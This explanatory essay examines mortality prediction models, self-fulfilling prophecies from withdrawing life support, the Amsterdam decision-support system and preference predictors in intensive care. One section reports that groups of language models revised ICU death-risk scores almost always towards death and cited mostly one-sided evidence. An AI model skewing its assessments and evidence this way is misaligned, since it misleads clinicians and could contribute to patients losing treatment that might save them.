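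After cardiac arrest, the main uncertainty is whether the brain will recover, and doctors combine several tests to predict this. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days. They looked for four bad signs: absent pupil and corneal reflexes, severely abnormal brain waves, no response in the cortex when a nerve in the arm was stimulated, and a very high blood level of an enzyme released by damaged nerve cells. A statistical model using age and three of these signs had an AUROC of 0.888. Adding the patient's best score on a scale of behavioural responses raised it to 0.925, though only 74 patients had complete data.

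Joynt and Schwarz noted that doctors predict about as well as the older scores, but direct comparisons with newer models are harder to find. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) compared a language model with intensive care specialists, but the task was to predict a complication of bleeding around the brain rather than death. The model was no better than the specialists at distinguishing patients who would develop the complication from those who would not. It wrongly rated patients low-risk less often, but only because it rated fewer patients low-risk overall.

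### Why a good score does not settle one case

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients who enter a unit will die. A model that correctly identifies 80% of the deaths and 80% of the survivors will flag 80 patients who die and 180 who live, so fewer than a third of the flagged patients die. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) reports almost the same proportion for patients in neurocritical care, using data from their first 24 hours. The model's AUROC at outside hospitals was 0.801, but only 30.3% of the patients in the high-risk group died.

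A stricter threshold makes the flag more reliable but identifies fewer patients. By day 14 in the German study, all 16 patients with at least two bad signs went on to have a poor outcome, but they were fewer than a quarter of the patients who did. The tests did not settle the prognosis for everyone else.

Even a perfectly calibrated 90% risk of death describes a group. Of 100 patients with readings like the woman's, about ten will live, and the model cannot predict whether she will be one of them. Another model with the same AUROC but different inputs might group her with other patients and give her a 75% risk. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (2026) notes that methods for measuring how far to trust a prediction for one patient are still poorly established. Doctors' forecasts have the same limits, so these limits are no reason to prefer a doctor's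 guess to a well-tested model. But because the forecast is only a probability, somebody has to decide what chance of survival is too low, which no measure of accuracy can settle.

### Language models and the drift towards death

Unlike the models above, general-purpose language models usually have not been trained specifically on records of who lived and who died, and their percentages may not be usable as probabilities. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several ways of prompting such models to predict death after a brain haemorrhage. The models were moderately good at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, but their classifications of patients as likely to live or die varied substantially with the prompt. *Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) found more promising results when the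 models also had summaries of earlier hospital stays, but it too calls for better calibration before they are used on patients.

Having several models work together does not seem to help. Yesil (2026), in *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk*, summarises a medRxiv preprint that tested groups of language models acting as specialists, which could review and revise their risk scores. It used 1,607 patient encounters from each of two ICU databases. The groups revised their scores in 84% of encounters in one database and 56% in the other, and the average predicted risk of death rose by 8 and 5 percentage points. Of the 761 revisions that crossed the decision threshold, 757 moved towards a prediction of death. The ability to distinguish patients who died from those who survived did not clearly improve. The revised answers listed more supporting evidence and less opposing evidence than those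 from a simpler fixed-voting system.

The higher average is an overestimate only if the first scores were not too low, and Yesil gives no actual death rate to check them against. The shift's one-sidedness is more worrying than its size. If reassessment had added real information, some patients' scores should have fallen.

### When the prediction causes the death

These accuracy figures compare predictions with patients' outcomes, but in intensive care the outcome often depends on someone's prediction, because most deaths follow a decision to forgo life support. *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for death in the ICU and 0.74 for survival at 30 days. One of the main predictors of ICU death was the patient's "therapeutic objectives". If those objectives included limits on treatment, the model's predictions partly reflected decisions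 doctors had already made.

A prediction can also be self-fulfilling if doctors act on it. In an invented example, a model flags 100 patients as hopeless, but ten of them would recover if treatment continued, and nobody knows which ten. Doctors withdraw life support from 90 patients, chosen at random, and all 90 die. On average, one of the ten who stay on treatment recovers.

The hospital's records now show one recovery among 100 flagged patients, a rate of 1%, but the true rate with treatment was 10%. Nine patients who would have recovered with treatment have died, and the records don't distinguish them from the 81 who would have died anyway. An auditor would find that the flag was right for 99 of the 100 patients, although it would have been right for only 90 if all of them had been fully treated. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it will predict a 1% chance of recovery for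 the next such patient. The lower estimate gives doctors a stronger reason to withdraw treatment, and if they withdraw it from all of the next 100, the recorded rate will fall to zero. The rate could also reach zero sooner by chance, because in about a third of such groups, none of the ten treated patients would be able to recover.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop, also hypothetical, involving a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. A hospital offers the machine only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they go without the machine and die. After the model is retrained, it predicts 0% for this group. If the machine later improves enough to save such patients, nobody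 finds out, because they are not offered it.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that the usual checks can miss this harm. In their simplest case, doctors treat two groups of patients until the model leads them to stop treating the group with the worse outlook. If the treatment had been helping that group, more of its members now die. These extra deaths widen the gap between the groups and raise the AUROC, which makes the model appear to have improved.

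Calibration is more revealing. In the invented example, a model that correctly gave the flagged patients a 10% chance would no longer match the records once doctors had acted on it. van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, for the same simple setting, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has either changed no treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. Lost calibration is therefore a warning that outcomes have changed, but it does not show whether they improved or worsened. For example, a model that predicts septic shock will appear to overestimate the risk if staff respond to its alerts and prevent the shock. The routine response to lost calibration is to retrain the model on the new records, which removes the warning but leaves any harm in place.

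### How often it happens

After doctors withdraw a patient's life support, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had continued it. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 specialists to estimate this for 1,431 patients at one American centre who had been unresponsive after a cardiac arrest and had died. Of these patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook, and 564 died from organ failure or another arrest. Groups of three or four specialists reviewed each case, and each specialist independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

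In 63.8% of cases at least one expert put that chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, and all of them did in only 18 cases. The 63.8% figure is the most likely to alarm people, but it depends on the most optimistic expert in each group. The median estimate was below 1%. However, the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Their disagreement is perhaps the more useful finding. In almost half of the cases they fell on different sides of the 1% line, which makes expert opinion an unreliable standard for judging a model.

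The records also reflect local custom. *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on models that researchers trained to predict withdrawal of life support, using data from 155,639 American patients with traumatic brain injury, 32,385 of whom had life support withdrawn. The hospital's own withdrawal rate was among the strongest predictors, alongside age and a coma score. If a mortality model were trained on the same records, its prognosis for a patient would presumably reflect some of that custom. Ayham Alkhachroum, one of the researchers, thinks the withdrawal models are useful for auditing hospitals but should not guide individual cases, because they predict "what is likely to happen, not what ought to happen".

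### Three ways to break the loop

In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. The table applies this to the 100 flagged patients, ten of whom would recover with treatment. In the middle column, doctors choose at random which ten to keep treating. In the last column, they choose the ten who look strongest, and five of those recover.

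| Weight of each death after withdrawal | Estimated recovery, random choice | Estimated recovery, strongest chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (counts in full) | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 26% |
| 0 (ignored) | 10% | 50% |

The right answer is 10% in both columns. Ignoring the deaths after withdrawal works when the choice of whom to keep treating was random, because the treated patients are then a fair sample. Real doctors keep treating the patients who seem most likely to live, and the better they are at judging this, the more over-optimistic the retrained model becomes. Statisticians can correct for this by giving a treated patient more weight when doctors were less likely to keep treating similar patients. As with VentPilot, the correction only accounts for reasons that are in the records. The treated group is also small, and one recovery in ten patients is compatible with a true rate from under 1%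 to about 45%.

A second remedy is to learn from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. Goetze and colleagues excluded patients whose life support was deliberately withdrawn in the first four weeks, and compared their results with a Korean registry and an Italian study in which such withdrawal was rare or absent. In those two cohorts, no patient with any recommended pair of bad signs had a good outcome. Together with the German result, this is good evidence that some patients cannot recover well, and that doctors can identify them without withdrawing life support and causing deaths that seem to confirm the prediction.

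The German numbers are small, however, so even with no good outcomes among 16 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The 39 patients excluded because of early withdrawal had signs at least as bad as those of patients who did badly under continued care, which Goetze and colleagues find reassuring. But the doctors had seen those signs when they decided to withdraw, so the comparison cannot rule out that a few of the 39 would have recovered. Elmer and colleagues add that where law or culture prevents withdrawal, doctors who expect a patient to die may still treat less intensively. The German study also counted as poor outcomes 25 people who were alive after a year with serious disability. The American study counted anyone who woke and left hospital as a good outcome, even if they depended on others, so some patients would have recovered by one study's definition but not the other's.

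The simplest remedy is to wait. In the German study, absent reflexes in the first week wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in 5 of 29 patients who later did well. By day 14 this fell to 1 of 33. Errors from brain-wave recordings fell from 2 of 19 to none of 20. Some patients also wake late. At the American centre, half of the withdrawals for poor neurological outlook took place within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients with good outcomes took 91 hours or more to wake.

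*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (2026) cites advice from the Neurocritical Care Society to wait at least 72 hours after severe brain injury. It also mentions patients who recovered well after doctors had postponed withdrawal only to arrange organ donation. Doctors often withdraw treatment sooner than 72 hours, and the median time to withdrawal among the brain-injured patients in Kusterbeck's report was 46.4 hours. Trials can make the delay compulsory. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025) sets out the protocol of TEMP-CARE, a trial of fever control after cardiac arrest. Doctors in the trial may not withdraw treatment on the basis of an expected poor outcome until a doctor who does not know the patient's trial group has assessed the patient at 72 hours.

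Waiting longer before withdrawing life support reduces mistakes, but withdrawal can still make the prediction come true. If doctors withdrew life support from every flagged patient on day 14 instead of day 3, the records would contain no recoveries among them after day 14. Waiting also means many more days of intensive treatment for people who mostly will not recover, some of whom would have refused it.

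### A forecast needs a treatment plan

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend prediction under intervention, which avoids part of the problem by estimating a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. The woman with pneumonia would have one probability of survival if ventilation continued for another week and a different one if it stopped today. An ordinary mortality model blends the two according to how often doctors continued or stopped ventilation in the past. Separating them requires data from randomised trials, or records complete enough to show why doctors treated some patients and not others.

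Vergano, Craxì and colleagues (2026) argue for this on philosophical grounds in *Sliding doors at the bedside*. They call survival or death a "conditional outcome" when it depends on both the patient's biology and a value-based choice about treatment. Their fictionalised example is Mrs Elizabeth, who is 58 and has advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those for breathing. She arrives at hospital unconscious, with dangerously high carbon dioxide in her blood. Her daughter wants her to have a breathing tube, but her son says she would refuse one.

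The team could give only comfort care, and she would die, or it could intubate her, and she would probably survive on long-term ventilation, which she considered worse than death. It chooses a short trial of ventilation through a mask. After two hours she wakes and shakes her head at the idea of a tube. The next day she types that she is ready to leave, the team removes the mask, and she dies 40 minutes later.

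Her test results on arrival fitted all three courses, so a model's single estimate of her risk of death would have depended on assuming one of them. Vergano and colleagues conclude that values help to determine prognosis itself. That is true of a single overall prognosis, but a separate prediction for each plan would keep values and prognosis apart. Her chance of surviving on a ventilator was a question of fact, while whether that life was worth having was for her to decide. Their warning applies most clearly after a death that followed from a choice, when staff may remember it as unavoidable.

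### Awareness that an examination can miss

Many of these models use the patient's responsiveness as an input. The model Pardo and colleagues tested, for example, includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores how a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. A patient who is aware but cannot move gets a low score, and retraining the model on that score will not reveal the error.

Some patients who seem unresponsive are aware. *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025) traces the evidence to a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. In 2006, researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis while they scanned her brain, and her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers. In a later study of 54 patients, five could do similar tasks, and one used them to answer personal yes-or-no questions. Doctors now call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. *Can she hear me?* (2026)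 estimates that up to one in four patients who seem unresponsive at the bedside have it. It is associated with earlier and fuller recovery, so missing it could make a prognosis too bleak.

The tests can also detect responses that aren't there. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published methods for finding responses to commands in brain-wave recordings, and ran them on recordings in which nobody had given the patient any of the commands. Seven methods found responses in at most 6.9% of patients. The other three found them in 14%, 22% and 23%, and in 12 to 27% of patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest. Repeating one of these three methods raised the share of patients with at least one positive result from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

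A false-positive rate of 23% would make a test much less useful at the bedside. If 20 of 100 unresponsive patients were aware and the test detected them all, it would also identify about 18 of the other 80 as aware, so nearly half of its positive results would be wrong. But when Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected a statistical error in the method with the 23% rate, false positives fell to 0.8% in new patients, and the method still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining a movement.

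## How would a machine weigh continuing against withdrawing life support?

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives the 82-year-old woman with pneumonia a 5% chance of leaving hospital alive if ventilation continues. Her daughter and her doctors may both accept that estimate, but the daughter may think the chance is worth another week of treatment while the doctors call further treatment futile. A machine weighing whether to continue or withdraw life support would therefore need a rule for turning forecasts and wishes into a choice.

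Such a rule could come from the concept of futility. Prince and colleagues reviewed the ethical literature on futility and found four main approaches, which they call quantitative, qualitative, rationing and process-based. They asked what AI could add to each. Most of the uses they describe are proposals, and they did not test any software.

### What futility can mean

Under the quantitative approach, a treatment is futile when its chance of doing good, or the amount of good it could do, is too low. Software could make the estimate more accurate, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off. The woman's 5% chance makes ventilation futile under a 10% cut-off but not under a 1% cut-off. Prince and colleagues call cut-offs such as 1% or 0.1% arbitrary, and note that a patient who is certain to die without treatment may reasonably want to take a very small chance.

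The qualitative approach is based on the kind of life that treatment would preserve. Prince and colleagues give the example of surgery for a blocked bowel in a permanently unconscious patient, who will remain unaware even if the operation succeeds. One tool they propose would use the patient's history, prognosis and goals to list in a table where the family and the doctors agree and disagree, so that they can correct factual mistakes before arguing about values. Another is a preference predictor, which estimates what the patient would have chosen.

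Even if both tools worked perfectly, and everyone accepted that the woman would survive with severe brain damage and would have been content with that, doctors who see no benefit in such a life could still call the treatment futile. The ethicists in the review disagree about how to handle such disputes, and neither tool can determine which view is right. Some would base the decision on the patient's own goals. Others would let doctors refuse an unreasonable request, such as one for a treatment that is very likely to cause serious harm and has little chance of success.

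Under the rationing approach, treatment should stop when its likely benefit does not justify its cost, or when another patient has a stronger claim to a scarce bed. Doctors sometimes tell families that a treatment is futile when the main reason for stopping it is that it costs too much. Software that reported cost and expected benefit separately would make that reason harder to hide, though Prince and colleagues know of no model that predicts both. They suggest ranking patients by cost and by chance of success, then multiplying the two ranks to get a single index. This seems the weakest of their ideas, because a difference of one percentage point in chance of success between two patients ranked next to each other counts as much as a difference of fifty. They accept that someone must decide what a fair allocation would be before any such model can be used.

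The process-based approach relies on a fair procedure instead of a definition. Prince and colleagues report that Texas lets a doctor withdraw futile treatment after consulting an ethics committee, while Canada does not let doctors withdraw it unilaterally and leaves the final decision to an independent board or the surrogate. AI might help early in a dispute. Prince and colleagues cite Family Winner, a program for divorcing couples in which each side scores the disputed items by importance and an algorithm divides them up. But divorce is a poor model for intensive care, because a couple can trade the house for the car, while a ventilator is either on or off. A time-limited trial mostly postpones that choice.

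Their more promising suggestion is that a hospital survey local people about which treatments are worth giving, then use software to compare a family's request with the answers. If 30% of the public would want ventilation for a 5% chance of survival, the daughter's request is not unusual. But the survey cannot show whether 30% is enough to oblige the doctors to continue.

None of these approaches lets a machine derive the threshold from data, because records of survival, cost and opinion show what happens and what people think, not what doctors ought to do. Prince and colleagues would leave the final responsibility with doctors or courts. They admit that a machine's forecast that contradicts the doctor's could turn a two-sided dispute into a three-sided one.

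### An earlier attempt: resuscitation

The designers of a tool that only advises must still decide what it should predict. A group in Zurich faced this problem with a narrower decision, whether to try to restart a patient's heart if it stops, which hospitals record in advance as the patient's code status. For *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2021) interviewed staff at a university hospital about how they make this decision and whether software might help. They found signs of time pressure, personal bias and too little knowledge of what patients wanted. The staff were considerably more open to AI support than the group had expected.

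Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Up close and personal*, lists five things that such a program could learn to predict:

- the code status the patient had
- the code status the patient would have wanted
- the status that doctor and patient would probably agree on after discussing it
- whether staff would in fact attempt resuscitation
- the status that would be best for the patient, given the likely outcomes

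A patient's file might call for resuscitation only because nobody had asked the patient, who would have refused it. A program trained on hospital records could learn what was on file and what staff did, but the records would often not show what the patient wanted. The group's design required patients to state their preferences for particular outcomes, which advance care planning was only beginning to collect. In March 2021 the group still hoped to build a pilot version. A later paper, *Patient preference predictors revisited*, treats the remaining barrier as a design problem, because these tools also have to suit the setting and the time available.

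### How the Amsterdam system gets its weights

In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (2026), Thoral, de Metz and colleagues in Amsterdam instead set out to estimate what other intensive care doctors would do. They used a discrete choice experiment, a method from economics that infers what people value from their choices. Doctors often find it hard to explain these decisions, partly because they make them by intuition, so the team showed them many invented patients, recorded what they would do, and calculated how much each feature must have counted.

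Intensive care specialists settled on twelve criteria in a series of meetings. Six cover the patient's age, frailty, life expectancy before admission, current suffering and expected further stay, and whether the patient is deteriorating or merely not improving. Five cover the expected impairment of the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and gut after intensive care. The last is whether the patient or family would find the expected physical disabilities acceptable.

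Thoral and colleagues first tried the experiment on 23 doctors, using short written case histories. After the doctors' feedback, they replaced the histories with a plain list of the criteria and removed medically implausible combinations. In the final version, they asked doctors whether they would continue treatment aimed at recovery. Doctors could answer yes, yes with a time-limited trial of one week, or no. The researchers invited 75 specialists and fellows (doctors in advanced training) at two hospitals. 26 specialists and 10 fellows completed all 25 cases, which produced 900 choices.

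A multinomial logit model turns these choices into weights. It gives each patient a score C for continuing and a score T for a time-limited trial, and fixes the score for withdrawal at 0. Each criterion has numbered levels, starting at 0. To get a score, the model multiplies the patient's level on each criterion by the weight for that criterion, adds up the results, and adds a constant. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is then:

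P(continue) = e^C / (e^C + e^T + 1)

The number e is about 2.718, and the 1 stands for withdrawal, whose score is 0 (e^0 = 1). Replacing the numerator with e^T gives the share for a time-limited trial, and replacing it with 1 gives the share for withdrawal. A computer finds the weights by adjusting them until the model gives the doctors' actual choices the highest possible probability.

### A worked example

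One example is a 70-year-old patient who is not improving. The patient scored 3–4 for frailty on admission (higher means frailer) and had a life expectancy of one to five years. Suffering is limited, and the doctors expect a couple more weeks in intensive care. Afterwards they expect moderate lung impairment and mild heart failure (class II on the New York Heart Association scale, NYHA), in which ordinary activity causes tiredness or breathlessness. They also expect a neurological disability of 2–3 on the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which means the patient could walk unaided but might need some help. The kidneys and gut should be fine. The form records the expected disabilities as "possibly acceptable".

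Five of the twelve entries are at level 0 and add nothing. The other seven change the scores as follows:

| Entry | Score for continuing | Score for a time-limited trial |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| Not improving | +1.250 | +0.282 |
| Age 70 (level 2) | −3.700 | −1.942 |
| Frailty 3–4 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
| Life expectancy 1–5 years | +0.487 | +0.341 |
| Heart failure, NYHA II | −0.849 | −0.218 |
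| Moderate lung impairment | −1.330 | −0.396 |
| Neurological disability, mRS 2–3 | −0.700 | −0.259 |
| Total | 1.358 | 1.038 |

Raising e to these totals gives 3.89 for continuing and 2.82 for a trial, and withdrawal counts as 1. The model divides each number by their sum, 7.71, and so predicts that about 50% of doctors would continue, 37% would choose a trial and 13% would withdraw.

Now suppose the last entry on the form is "most likely unacceptable" instead. That takes 3.28 off the score for continuing and 1.94 off the score for a trial. The patient's organs and prognosis have not changed, but the model now predicts that 64% would withdraw. The table also applies the same weights to younger and older patients who are otherwise identical:

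| Age | Expected disability | Continue | Time-limited trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Possibly acceptable | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 40 | Most likely unacceptable | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| 70 | Possibly acceptable | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 70 | Most likely unacceptable | 9% | 26% | 64% |
| 85 | Possibly acceptable | 23% | 40% | 37% |
| 85 | Most likely unacceptable | 2% | 13% | 85% |

The reversal at 70 holds when both weights for the patient's values move together to either end of their 95% confidence intervals. The predicted share for withdrawal ranges from 46% to 79%, and withdrawal remains the most common choice throughout.

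The patient's values should be able to change the result, but the form records them crudely. It combines the patient's values and the family's in a single entry, although the two may differ. The entry has only two levels, while the pilot had three, including one for patients who would accept some limitations but not others. It also has no level for unknown values. After a hurried conversation with the daughter, a doctor might still be unsure what her mother would accept. The doctor would have to choose one of the two levels anyway, and that choice could change the model's prediction from mostly continuing to mostly withdrawing.

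### A forecast of colleagues' choices

The finished system is a web page where a doctor enters the twelve criteria and sees the percentage of colleagues who would make each choice. It marks entries that favour continuing in green and those that favour withdrawal in red. Anyone can trace the result to particular entries, which makes the system easier to check than many machine-learning models. It also avoids a weakness of hospital records, which seldom include the considerations that doctors weigh.

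The percentage is a forecast of what colleagues would choose, not the patient's chance of recovery or the probability that withdrawal is right. *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, distinguishes guidelines, which set out what a doctor should do, from its model, which describes what a group of experts would do. If the experts share a mistaken view, the model will consistently reproduce it.

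The percentages are also less precise than they look. The model assumes that all the doctors share one set of weights, so a prediction of 50% could mean that half of them would always continue life support and half never would, or that all of them were undecided. The model fits well by the usual standard for its type (a McFadden's ρ² of 0.25). On average, it gave the option a doctor chose a probability of about 45% (the geometric mean), compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three options. That figure comes from the same 900 choices used to set the weights, so the model would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

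The answer also depends on which doctors supply the choices. Thoral and colleagues found no significant difference between the two hospitals, but they found one between specialists and fellows, with the fellows giving more weight to frailty. The predicted share in favour of withdrawing treatment from the 70-year-old with "possibly acceptable" disability is 21% when the weights are estimated from the specialists alone and less than 2% when the fellows' weights are used. Ten fellows are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap illustrates how much the choice of experts could matter. More than half of the doctors invited did not complete the experiment, and they might have chosen differently.

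Ordinary people might also choose differently. In similar experiments that Thoral and colleagues cite, the general public was more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal. Thoral and colleagues recommend testing the model with the public and patient associations, and say a discrepancy would not necessarily be a problem. But if the two groups would make different choices for the same patient, somebody has to decide whose weights the system should use. The Amsterdam system still relies on human judgment, that of 36 doctors, for the threshold that the concepts of futility left open.

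Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system may reinforce majority opinion. They think showing percentages instead of a recommendation reduces this risk, but a doctor who sees that 64% of colleagues would withdraw life support may well feel some pressure to agree. Ten Broeke and colleagues suggest updating such systems with each new real-life choice, which could make the problem worse because the model would learn from decisions it had already influenced, much as a prognostic model can learn from its own self-fulfilling prophecies. After some years, strong agreement among doctors might partly reflect their use of the same software.

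### Age and length of stay

Age was the most important criterion. Each additional 15 years of age divides the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing by more than six. In the example, the model predicts that more doctors would continue treating a 40-year-old who would probably find the disability unacceptable (61%) than a 70-year-old who might accept it (50%). This is partly because the model adds up the weights without letting age change how much the patient's values count. It also treats every 15-year step as equal, although Thoral and colleagues found that separate weights for each age fitted better. They kept the simpler version because it is easier to interpret.

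Thoral and colleagues had expected frailty to matter more than it did. They suggest that doctors may use frailty to decide whom to admit, and age to judge how much treatment is proportionate afterwards. Doctors may also have used age as a rough substitute for prognosis, because the form gave no diagnosis or estimate of the chance of survival. They may have assumed, for example, that a patient of 85 was more likely to die than one of 40. If so, part of the weight on age reflects a guess about prognosis, and a system that also received a mortality forecast might count the same risk twice. But the doctors may equally have thought that an older person has less life to lose, which is a value judgement. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the weights cannot show why a criterion mattered.

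Length of stay had the opposite result. Doctors had said in the early meetings that it would influence them, but their choices did not differ significantly between patients who needed a couple more weeks and those who needed a couple more months. In the worked example, the longer stay leaves the share for continuing at about 50%. Doctors may have been wrong about how they decide. Thoral and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Doctors may put little weight on length of stay because they know they predict it poorly, or the figure may have meant little to them without a diagnosis.

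The result also does not rule out a real effect, since the confidence interval runs from a 43% reduction in the odds of continuing with a longer stay to a 57% increase. Nor does it show whether the doctors were secretly rationing beds. A patient who stays for months uses far more of the unit's resources, but these patients were invented, so no one else was waiting for their beds, and the experiment left out staffing and bed pressure.

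### From invented cases to real ones

Invented cases let researchers vary one feature independently of the others, and they raise no privacy problems. But a doctor who ticks "no, discontinue" on a form does not have to face a family or watch a patient die. The experiment also captured a single moment, whereas real doctors reassess a patient repeatedly. The system can predict that doctors would start a time-limited trial, but not what they should conclude at the end of the week.

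Four of the study's eleven researchers also had a commercial interest in the method through their ties to Councyl, the Delft company that developed the technology. One owns the company, one is a cofounder and two are employees. Thoral and colleagues report that these four designed the choice experiment and that the two employees analysed the data with the lead author. The study had no funding, and the team has published the responses and the code, so anyone can check the calculations. The data cannot show whether doctors who used the system would make better decisions, because the study did not try it on real patients.

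The closest thing to such a test is a study of newborns, *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues, 2025). Mulia is one of the two Councyl employees on the Amsterdam study. The team applied the same method to necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys the bowel of very premature babies. When it becomes severe, doctors and parents may have to choose between surgery and comfort care. The team took 40 past cases from a hospital in Groningen, half in which the baby had surgery and half in which the baby received comfort care. Senior doctors entered each baby's details from the records, and the team then ran two models, one based on the choices of 17 experts from the same hospital and the other on those of 62 experts from across the Netherlands.

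The local model agreed with the real decision in 85% of cases and the national model in 80%. The team chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, which inflated these figures. For the national model, the team counted any score below 89% in favour of surgery as advice for comfort care. Agreement with past decisions also does not show that those decisions were right. Every baby in the comfort care group died, so nobody can check whether surgery would have saved some of them.

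For each baby, the national model predicted the percentage of experts who would advise surgery. Among the babies who received comfort care, the median prediction was 67.5%, and about three quarters of the predictions were above 56%. A doctor who treated the percentage as a majority vote would therefore have operated on most of the babies whose own doctors had chosen comfort care. Experts may recommend surgery more readily on a form than for a baby in front of them, or the form may have missed something that the doctors and parents knew.

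## Can software say what an unconscious patient would have wanted?

In the Amsterdam model, a single entry about which disabilities a patient would accept could change the forecast from continued treatment to withdrawal. Somebody has to supply that information for the 82-year-old woman on the ventilator without being able to ask her, and the obvious place to look is an advance directive. Baumann, Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *Translation of patients’ advance directives in intensive care units*, reviewed 17 studies of these documents. The largest analysed patients who had died or whose treatment doctors had limited. Of these patients, 49% in North America had a directive, compared with 13% in Central Europe, about 4% in Asia and none in Africa.

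Even when a patient has written a directive, staff may not see it or may misjudge whether it applies. At one German hospital, 293 intensive care patients said they had written a directive, but only 93 of these were in the records. In a Spanish survey, 91% of staff did not check whether their patients had one. In another German study, of patients who had died in intensive care, doctors had set aside half of the directives because the patient's condition did not seem to match the one described. Reviewers who later read the records found a match in 89% of cases.

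### How often relatives guess right

Without a usable directive, the daughter has to decide as her mother would have, a standard called substituted judgment. Prince and colleagues report that surrogates get patients' preferences wrong in a third to a half of cases. The lower figure matches a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the review pooled 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

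Surrogates are wrong about half the time in some scenarios, but less often on average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% across similar studies, with a range from 33% to 100%. In one of these studies, from 1994, 50 surrogates averaged 67%, with accuracy ranging from 57% to 81% depending on the scenario. Prince and colleagues also write that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with these averages if chance means a coin toss.

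It is unclear whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* cites evidence that it may not, and may only make them less likely to answer that they don't know. The 1994 study found a sizeable improvement among those who had talked, but the study was small.

### How often people change their minds

Even a correct record of what the woman once said might be out of date. Prince and colleagues cite the usual figure, from a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, think that earlier reviews made preferences look too stable because those reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. They reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients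 in total. In ten of them, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

That result depends partly on how Murali and colleagues counted changes. They classed a patient as unstable after a single change at any point, so patients who were asked more often had more chances to change. If people hold one firm view but give the wrong answer 10% of the time, through tiredness or misreading, 18% will seem to have changed their minds when asked twice, and 52% when asked seven times. Among the better studies, each additional assessment was associated with about 7 percentage points more instability, some of which may come from such errors.

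The changes are not entirely random, though. Individual studies linked them to depression, a recent hospital stay and a mistaken understanding of the prognosis. None linked them to age or gender, so those traits would not help a program guess whose earlier answer is out of date.

Murali and colleagues left out acute illness, which is what brought the woman to intensive care. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and recorded how they rated what mattered to them. The importance of being comfortable stayed the same for 86% of them, but the importance of extending life did so for only 61%. This is a problem for anyone designing a predictor, because a decision about life support depends more on how much the patient values extending life.

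### Two ways to build a predictor

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a preference predictor based on population surveys. Researchers ask many people which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and record traits such as age, sex and religion. They then fit a statistical model that relates these traits to the answers. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters her traits, her prognosis and the treatment under discussion, and the program returns the probability that she would want it.

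*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes a case involving an imaginary program called CareDecider. The patient is in a coma with little chance of recovery, and the choice is between feeding her artificially and letting her die. She had once created a profile in which she called herself strongly religious. In the invented database, 97% of strongly religious people want life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances, so the program infers that she would want it too. But it has no information about what she thought of feeding tubes, and she could belong to the other 3%.

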